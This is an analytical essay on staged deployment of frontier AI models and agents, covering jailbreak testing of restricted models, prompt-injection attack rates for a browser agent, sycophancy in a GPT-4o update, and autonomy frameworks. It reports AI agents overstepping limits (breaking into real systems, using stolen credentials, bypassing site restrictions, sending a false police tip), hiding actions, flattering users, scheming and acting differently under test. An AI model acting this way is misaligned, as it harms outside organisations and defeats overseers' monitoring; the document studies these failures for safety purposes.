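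The first outside users were the members of Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Their terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic's staff had been using early versions since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. In rare cases during testing and internal use, an early version took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and in a few cases it seemed to hide what it had done.

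Anthropic notes that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model. The decision to withhold it was probably sensible, but because it was not made under a rule, there were no set criteria for lifting the restriction.

The partner stage also could not test the safeguards that a public version would need. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse, monitored the partners' requests but did not block them, because defenders have to do things that look like attacks. Anthropic ran its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding ways around the safeguards, on models that were already public.

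Anthropic therefore tried blocking on a weaker model. A week after announcing Glasswing, it released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public with safeguards that blocked prohibited and high-risk cybersecurity requests. It had also experimented with reducing the model's hacking skills during training. The release exposed the safeguards to members of the public, some of them presumably hostile, while limiting what a successful attacker would gain. But a weaker model is also a less valuable target, so the results came from easier conditions than the ones Anthropic wanted to enter next.

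On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. That count was good evidence that the model was useful, but it did not measure misuse. It was also a poor measure of the defenders' head start, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it, and the announcement describes checking, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck.

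Anthropic said in the same announcement that general release would require "highly robust safeguards" against misuse, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed them yet.

### The public release a week later

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, saying its safeguards were now robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version with only the biology safeguards lifted, so permitted uses would depend on the user.

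Fable 5's classifiers work as a limiter. When they detect a request about hacking or most kinds of biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

The main evidence came from people trying to defeat the limiter. A jailbreak gets round a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak makes the model respond as if it had none. Outsiders in the bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. An external partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt.

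Anthropic argued that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. That aim is reasonable, but the company did not say how slow or costly was enough, so it is unclear what the Institute would have had to find to delay the launch. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it was "feeling more confident" in its guardrails, but an outsider could not tell which result had changed the company's assessment since 2 June.

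Anthropic also took a very large step, from serving about 200 organisations to releasing a model that it soon described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Even if each organisation had 1,000 people using Mythos Preview, reaching 100 million users would be a 500-fold increase, far too large for a clean record to add much confidence. Anthropic did add Fable 5 to its subscription plans in stages, but it did so because it expected more demand than it could serve.

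### The June directive

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to immediately suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. It argued that the technique was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It also argued that recalling models on such grounds would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a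 transparent process for doing so.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, even though the limiter did fail.

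Anthropic trained another classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. His statement is too vague for the next developer to work out what would trigger an order or end one.

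Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure. Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but has not said what score would make it withdraw a model.

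The split between public and restricted versions has continued. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later model that the public can use only as Fable 5.2, with safeguards, while vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for fuller access.

### GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

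The preview began on 26 June with access for 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that The Information obtained that the government was "approving access customer by customer".

OpenAI had already used over 700,000 GPU hours (hours of computing on specialised chips) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It had also tested whether the flagship version, Sol, crossed the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own, and OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the threshold. During the preview, OpenAI wanted to learn whether the safeguards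 restrained misuse and hindered legitimate work.

OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would put GPT-5.6 on general release on 9 July. This followed further testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and meetings with officials (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), but he did not say which test results had prompted them. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI restricted the most sensitive capabilities to trusted defenders, who need hardware-backed passkeys to use its most cyber-focused models.

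It is unclear who certified this envelope. Axios' source described a government green light. A White House official replied that no permission was "required or granted", since an executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing. The order set up a voluntary arrangement in which companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before a wider release (Fortune, 2026). If the government approved each customer but not the release, OpenAI remained responsible for the largest step.

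The table sets out what each stage could have told the developers, and whether they had said publicly what would make them stop.

| Stage in 2026 | What the developer measured | Result that would have stopped the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for about 50 organisations, April | Flaws found, and signs of misuse by partners | Weak safeguards; stated in advance, but without a test or a number |
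| Opus 4.7 for the public, April | How cybersecurity blocks worked in public use | None stated |
| Mythos Preview for about 150 more, June | As in April | Weak safeguards, again without a test or a number |
| Fable 5 for the public, June | Resistance to jailbreaks, and how often the fallback acted | None stated for withdrawing it |
| GPT-5.6 for 20 partners, June | Jailbreaks, unnecessary blocks, and CAISI's tests | None stated for the preview; the Critical threshold already existed |

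OpenAI said on the first day of its preview that it planned a general release "in the coming weeks". It might well have delayed the release if testers had found something alarming, and CAISI may have had unpublished criteria. But a team that announces its next step without saying what would cancel it will find it easy to explain away an awkward result, as Gulfstream's engineers did.

### What trusted partners cannot reveal

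Suppose one user in 100,000 would use a model for a serious cyberattack. A preview with 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 1 per cent chance of including at least one such person. A public service with 100 million users would have about 1,000 of them. Developers could therefore run a preview without any incidents and learn almost nothing about how well the safeguards would work against these users.

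Vetting makes this worse, because the developer chooses partners so that none of them will attack. A longer preview with the same security engineers would not help, because it would still include no criminals. Friendly users can reveal other problems, such as unnecessary blocks or reckless actions on ordinary requests. Anthropic's staff, for example, did not have to be hostile to see early versions of Mythos Preview misbehave.

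To learn about hostile users, developers have to pay people to act like them. Even then, the tests support only limited conclusions about wider use. If each hour of the Fable 5 bug bounty had been an independent attempt, the zero-failure bound after 1,000 hours would be about 3 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. Equally skilled attackers could then find up to 30 in 10,000 hours without contradicting the test result. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from one another, and one success can spread to thousands of people in a day.

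A developer could get a more representative sample of users by opening the model to a random 1 per cent of ordinary accounts. That would include roughly 1 per cent of the hostile users too, unless they opened extra accounts to get in. The developer might still get no warning of a jailbreak, because an attacker who found one early could keep it secret until the model reached everyone.

### The GPT-4o update

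A test on ordinary users can also fail because the developer measures the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

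The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version and OpenAI compared their responses with everyone else's. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of its launch checks tested for it. The company gave the good test results more weight than the testers' vague unease and launched the update.

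The A/B test couldn't have settled the matter, because users will probably like a more flattering model. Adding more users would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked it. The testers' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on user approval, so OpenAI should have investigated it before proceeding.

The people most at risk were also too few to affect an average. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, there would be about 350,000 such people among 500 million users, but only about seven in a test with 10,000 users. Those seven might also give high ratings to a model that endorsed their delusions.

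By Sunday, 27 April, user feedback and internal checks had shown OpenAI that something was wrong. That night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said that it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results looked good, and would add a trial phase for volunteers. Volunteers may be more enthusiastic and experienced than the average user, which would bias the sample.

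### Weights that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw the update because it controlled the computers that ran GPT-4o. The company that hosts a model can also close accounts, add classifiers and study suspicious requests. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests.

None of this works once a developer publishes a model's weights, the parameters needed to run it. Users can copy the weights, remove external classifiers, and retrain the model to comply with requests it used to refuse. If the developer later discovers a dangerous capability, it can delete its own download page but not the copies. People could keep using the model as before even if the developer narrowed the certified envelope.

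Restricting the first recipients offers little protection either, because a single leak makes the weights public. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A developer that intends to publish weights should therefore finish its reversible stages before publishing, by hosting the model and letting outsiders attack it with the safeguards removed. Tests with the safeguards on would be poor evidence, since anyone with the published weights can remove the safeguards. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers time to study the smaller models, but each stage was irreversible.

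Some effects of releasing a model are irreversible even when the developer hosts it. A user who has obtained a working exploit keeps it after the developer closes the account. Competitors can also "distil" a hosted model by training another on its answers, which is why Fable 5's classifiers screen for this. Anthropic worries that someone could then release the copy without safeguards.

### Whether staging is worth the delay

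OpenAI complied with the request for a limited preview but opposed making such previews the norm, arguing that they keep the best tools from ordinary users and cyber defenders. A stronger argument against them is that a preview for trusted partners probably won't reveal faulty safeguards, because the partners aren't trying to break them. If the safeguards do work, the preview delays a public release that could happen now. Either way, the developer would learn more from spending the same weeks on red teaming, which means paying people to attack the system.

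This is a good argument against using a partner preview to test safeguards, but a preview can also limit the damage while attackers and testers are finding out whether the safeguards work. Suppose a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy takes three days to notice, however many people are using the model. Releasing the model to 1 per cent of users first would cut the harm in those three days by about 99 per cent. This protection is worth less the more confident a developer is in its safeguards, but Fable 5 had passed thousands of hours of red teaming when Amazon's researchers found their bypass.

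Limiting the number of users helps much less when one skilled person could do most of the harm. A random 1 per cent of 100 million users is still a million people, and one of them might be able to attack a power grid. For that kind of risk, vetting users works better than limiting their number, even though it produces a biased sample.

Staging also gives defenders time, which justifies Glasswing better than it does the GPT-5.6 preview. Glasswing's partners had about two months to look for flaws before the public got a model of similar power, whereas OpenAI's had 13 days. The head start is temporary, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. A developer that delays a release for this reason should therefore track how many serious flaws defenders have fixed, and say beforehand how many would be enough.

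## Giving AI agents more tools and less supervision

A developer can also expand an agent's operating envelope by adding tools, connecting more accounts, permitting irreversible actions, letting the agent run longer before a person checks its work, or having several agents work together. The users and tasks may stay the same, but mistakes do more harm. An agent with access to a mailbox might delete an email it misreads, while a chatbot would only write a bad summary of it.

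*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) divides an agent's autonomy into four levels. At L0 the agent suggests actions and a person approves each one. At L1 it proposes a whole plan for approval. At L2 it acts within set limits and asks for help when unsure, and at L3 it acts alone and reports afterwards. Each level requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark than the one below, though engineers must choose the numbers themselves. A certificate covers only one version of the agent.

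An agent can have different levels for different tasks. The airline's agent could assign seats at L2 while staying at L0 for cancellations, because staff can correct a wrong seat assignment but cannot restore a cancelled booking once someone else has bought the place. Low levels can also expose faults with little harm. Tuan and Sanyal used shadow mode, in which an agent works through cases without its decisions taking effect, to run an agent that screens new customers for a Vietnamese bank. The agent processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches on a UN sanctions list, because a misconfigured rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

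*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes allowing more autonomy only where the developer has a measurable warning signal, a control action chosen in advance and a named person to handle the problem. For the airline, the signal could be the share of refunds that staff later reverse. If it passed 2 per cent, the agent would need approval again, and the duty manager would investigate. The paper is conceptual and reports no trial of this rule, but it calls for stopping criteria, which most of the model releases in 2026 lacked.

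### Anthropic's browser agent

Claude in Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's models read pages, click links and fill in forms using a person's logins. Its main hazard is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes a test in which an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation.

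Anthropic began the pilot with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Claude asked for permission before high-risk actions such as purchases, and Anthropic blocked it from financial sites. In 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, hidden instructions succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without the new defences and 11.2 per cent with them. The software developer Simon Willison called 11.2 per cent "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents without complete protection could be a good idea.

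Anthropic justified the pilot by arguing that internal testing cannot reproduce the variety of sites people visit and requests they make. It had also measured the 11.2 per cent figure in an autonomous mode, whereas by default users had to approve risky actions. This is a fair defence of a small pilot, but it depends on the approvals, and Anthropic later removed most of them. The pilot was also unlikely to attract real attackers, who had little reason to write attacks for 1,000 people.

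The table combines the dates in Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* with the attack rates that the company published at each stage.

| Stage | Users | New powers | Attacks that succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Read, click and navigate | 11.2% |
| September 2025 | 10,000, then the whole waitlist | Long tasks in the background; several tabs at once | None in the release notes |
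| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | Scheduled tasks; a whole plan after one approval | 1.4% (Opus 4.5) |
| December 2025 | All paid plans | Repeat a recorded workflow; work with a coding agent | None in the release notes |
| General release, 2026 | All paid plans | Act without approval for each action | 0 to 0.3%, on a harder test |

The September step is the hardest to justify. Anthropic had said it wanted the attack rates "much closer to zero" before releasing the extension more widely. In November, it tested several models against an automated attacker that made 100 attempts in each environment. With the launch safeguards, attacks succeeded 10.7 per cent of the time against Sonnet 4 and 10.8 per cent against Sonnet 4.5, which became the default in late September. Unless Anthropic had already added some of its newer safeguards by September, it gave the agent longer tasks and at least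 ten times as many users while the attack success rate stayed about the same.

By November the new safeguards had cut the rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0 per cent without safeguards to 1.4 per cent. Anthropic said that even 1 per cent "still represents meaningful risk", but it went ahead with the expansion. The rate kept falling, and with Opus 4.8 Anthropic reported less than 0.08 per cent on its internal test of known attack techniques.

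Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that the company retired its original evaluation after no attack succeeded against its newest models, and replaced it with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. On the new test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time without safeguards and 16.7 per cent with the best safeguards available in November 2025. Those safeguards therefore stopped only about 5 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with more than 80 per cent on the old test. Anthropic also changed the model's settings and its grading method, so the two tests are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap is so large that the 1.4 per cent success rate on the old test probably reflected weak attacks more than a robust agent.

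For the general release, Anthropic added a classifier that compares each proposed action with the user's request and blocks it if they do not match. With this classifier and improved detectors for suspicious web content, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. This is much better evidence than Anthropic had in November. But attackers choose how strong their attacks are and will now design new ones around the classifier, so it is safest to assume that these results will become outdated, as the last test's did.

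The number of attempts an attacker gets also matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 did far better, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and a success rate of only 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts in Gray Swan's general test. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those that users will meet, up to 2.3 per cent of all scenarios could still be vulnerable.

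### OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers to its more expensive plans. It opened them to people paying $20 a month on 2 December, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, using the accounts the user connects.

An agent that acts on its own initiative is harder to check. Anthropic's classifier can check whether an action matches what the user requested, but if nobody requested anything, a monitor can only compare the action with the user's general wishes. Each connected account also creates new combinations of abilities. An agent that can only read private email and one that can only post to a website may each be fairly safe, but an agent that can do both could publish the email.

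OpenAI's published evidence for an earlier model would not have settled whether the December step was safe. VentureBeat notes that the GPT-5.2 system card included scores on prompt-injection benchmarks, but did not break down attack rates by the setting in which an agent works or show how they changed with repeated attempts. An outsider would want those figures for Dots with email and payment accounts connected, along with the number of purchases that the autumn's users had to reverse. Starting with the expensive plans limited how many people could be harmed, but the price of a subscription is a poor guide to how many attackers will email the subscriber.

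### Anthropic's withdrawal from the live internet

In 2026 Anthropic had to reduce the permissions its agents had inside the company. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests and told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Fortune (2026) reports that in one case a software package from the exercise was live for about an hour and ended up on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then obtained and used.

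The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The Institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in these tests.

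Anthropic paused some training that summer and reassigned staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its previous work.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four more kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

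*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), access will stay off until Anthropic is confident it can control its agents.

This was a sensible contraction. It removed the permission that all the harmful actions on outside websites depended on, without waiting for anyone to fix each behaviour separately. But "confident" is a vaguer condition than the exit criteria that Anthropic set for its teams in the summer. The suspension also weakens the evidence about how an agent will treat real websites, because the agent browses only imitations. Anthropic could restore access in steps, starting with sites whose owners have agreed to take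 part and with tools that can read pages but not submit forms.

### Evidence about one agent does not cover a team

Running 20 copies of the airline's agent on separate bookings is more of the same kind of operation. But having several agents divide up one job creates new conditions, because each agent responds to the others' messages and relies on their work.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on software and consulting tasks and found that teams could act less safely than a single agent. It attributed much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. Making one agent responsible for safety helped, as did having a coordinator write down the safety requirements for everyone. Letting the agents discuss the work in a group chat or criticise one another did not reliably help.

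AI agents that each pass a test alone can do worse as a team if each leaves the checking to the others. Suppose an agent working alone always checks for a certain fault and catches it 90 per cent of the time. Five such agents checking independently would all miss it only once in every 100,000 jobs where it occurs. But if each agent relies on the others and checks only 10 per cent of the time, its chance of catching the fault falls to 9 per cent, and all five miss it in 0.91⁵, or 62 per cent, of those jobs. The team would then be about six times as likely as the single agent to let the fault through.

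Most of the evidence described so far is about single agents. Anthropic says each of its four cybersecurity incidents involved one Claude instance and that Claude never tried to coordinate with other agents. This makes the incidents less alarming, but they also provide little evidence about how a team of agents would behave. A developer who moves from one agent to several should test the team as a new system, with roles divided as they will be in use.

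### Letting agents earn autonomy

Several proposals would let an agent gain permissions automatically as its record improves. *Safe-SDL*, the framework for AI-run laboratories, would let a system under continuous human monitoring start working alone within strict limits after "typically hundreds of successful operations" without an incident. Any incident or breach of a limit would return it to closer supervision, and it could not advance again until staff had found the cause and checked the repair.

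The automatic demotion is a good rule, but hundreds of operations are too few to rule out frequent failures. By the zero-failure formula, at 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent after 300 clean operations and 0.6 per cent after 500. At the 1 per cent rate, a laboratory running 50 operations a day would have a failure every two days on average. That might be tolerable if a failure meant a spoiled sample, but not if it meant a toxic release. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean operations.

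An agent can also pass by trying again. If its true failure rate is 1 per cent and the count simply restarts after each failure, it will on average reach 300 clean operations in a row after

(0.99^−300 − 1) / 0.01 ≈ 1,940

operations, or about 39 days at 50 a day. The framework's demand for a repair is what prevents this, and it works only if the repair really lowers the failure rate. Staff who find no cause and restart the count will eventually promote almost any agent.

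The laboratory should also record each time a technician steps in to prevent harm, as testers should when a limiter does so, and count each intervention as a failure when deciding whether the robot can work alone.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a more careful scheme, in which an agent's authority depends on evidence that still applies. A piece of evidence, e, counts at time t only if

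Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)

are both true, where Xₜ describes the agent and its surroundings at that time. Suppose testers evaluated a trading agent in calm markets and then prices begin to swing wildly. The test results are still valid, because nothing was wrong with the tests, but they no longer apply. The system would then shrink the agent's authority, perhaps by lowering its trading limits or allowing it only to make recommendations. New evidence could raise the authority again, up to a ceiling that a person has set.

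The scheme also deals with actions already under way. Each change in authority gets a new version number. If the agent queues a trade under version 41 and its limit shrinks before the trade goes out, the version changes to 42, so the system rejects the trade and the agent has to ask again. This matters for fast agents, which could otherwise act on permissions they no longer have.

Shajari insists that the parts of an agent that propose actions must not be able to change the policy, the decisions about evidence or the agent's own authority. Otherwise the agent could expand its authority by marking its own tests as passed, even without intending to deceive. Similarly, when an agent rewrites its own instructions or memory, the new version does not automatically keep the old version's authority.

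Shajari tested the scheme only in simulated trading, where it reduced authority, restored it and rejected outdated orders as designed. The tests are evidence that the software follows its rules, but Shajari acknowledges that they do not show the rules would prevent harm. Someone still has to list the conditions under which each piece of evidence applies, and the scheme will not reduce authority in response to a condition that nobody thought of. The organisation must also set its own policy on how much evidence is enough, and Shajari leaves the risks of several agents acting together to future work.

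### Whether behaviour changes gradually

Flight testers can learn from small steps because an aircraft's behaviour usually changes gradually with airspeed, although it can also change abruptly, as it does in flutter. For a language model, the closest thing to airspeed in the published tests is the number of attempts an attacker makes. Against Opus 4.5, the attacker's success rate rose from 4.7 per cent with one attempt to 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. An engineer who had only the first figure and assumed the attempts were independent would have predicted 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for 100. The first prediction is fairly close, and the second errs on the side of caution by overestimating the attacker's success. Some of a model's behaviour therefore changes gradually enough to extrapolate.

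Training can produce much less predictable changes. An Anthropic paper published in November 2025 described an experimental model trained on real coding environments. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so. A developer watching only its coding scores would have had no warning. Because retraining changes the system, a careful team would repeat its earlier tests afterwards, but these would have to include tests of behaviour that seems unrelated to the training.

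Improvement on one measured behaviour also does not rule out other kinds of misbehaviour. After Anthropic reported substantial improvement on its older tests of blackmail by agents, researchers writing on its alignment blog described agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a human to act for them. Anthropic presents these as case studies to help developers build measurements, so they do not establish how common such behaviour is. But they give reason to doubt that a single score could serve the purpose that damping serves in a flutter test.

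Permissions are even harder to expand gradually, because many are all or nothing. Developers can raise a spending limit from $200 to $250, but an agent either can send email or cannot. Each new tool can also be combined with every existing one, so adding an eleventh tool creates ten new pairs on top of the existing 45. The best substitute for a smaller step is to restrict the new tool's effects. Developers could, for example, let the agent email only colleagues at first.

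### Whether testing changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, whereas an aircraft flies the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. The experimental model in the November 2025 paper reportedly hid its real goal 70 per cent of the time. If an agent like that were being considered for more tools and less supervision, its clean record would make it look safer than it was.

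The cybersecurity incidents give mixed evidence on whether models act more cautiously when they believe a situation is real. According to Fortune, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped once it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise. Mythos 5, however, still took offensive actions after researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

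That experiment is some evidence that tests can show how a model will act outside them. But it is based on one transcript from a task that instructed the model to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Developers could learn more by running the same tasks many times with stronger and weaker hints that the situation is real. If the failure rates differ, the higher rate is the safer basis for an expansion step, and a large difference is a reason to distrust the rest of the test results.

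### Whether anyone can catch a departure in time

Flight testers watch the instruments live and can usually tell the pilot to slow down. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, none of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions before the company told them. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. It didn't find a fourth, from January 2026, until August, because the search had left out a set of transcripts from agents that the company wrongly believed had no internet access.

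Smaller departures can be just as hard to notice. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, one of the actions described in the October report. The tip went to spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic has since improved its monitoring. It widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as severe as the first four. However, Claude may overlook the same things as the model it is reviewing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

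Blocking in advance is the right design for irreversible actions. If an agent uses a tool every five seconds and a person takes ten minutes to respond to an alert, the agent will act another 120 times before anyone intervenes. But a classifier that looks for escapes would probably not have stopped the false police tip, because the agent was using web access it was allowed to have. For permitted tools, developers need a check on the action itself, such as holding every form submission until a person approves it. They can leave reversible actions for later if someone reviews them while they can still be undone.
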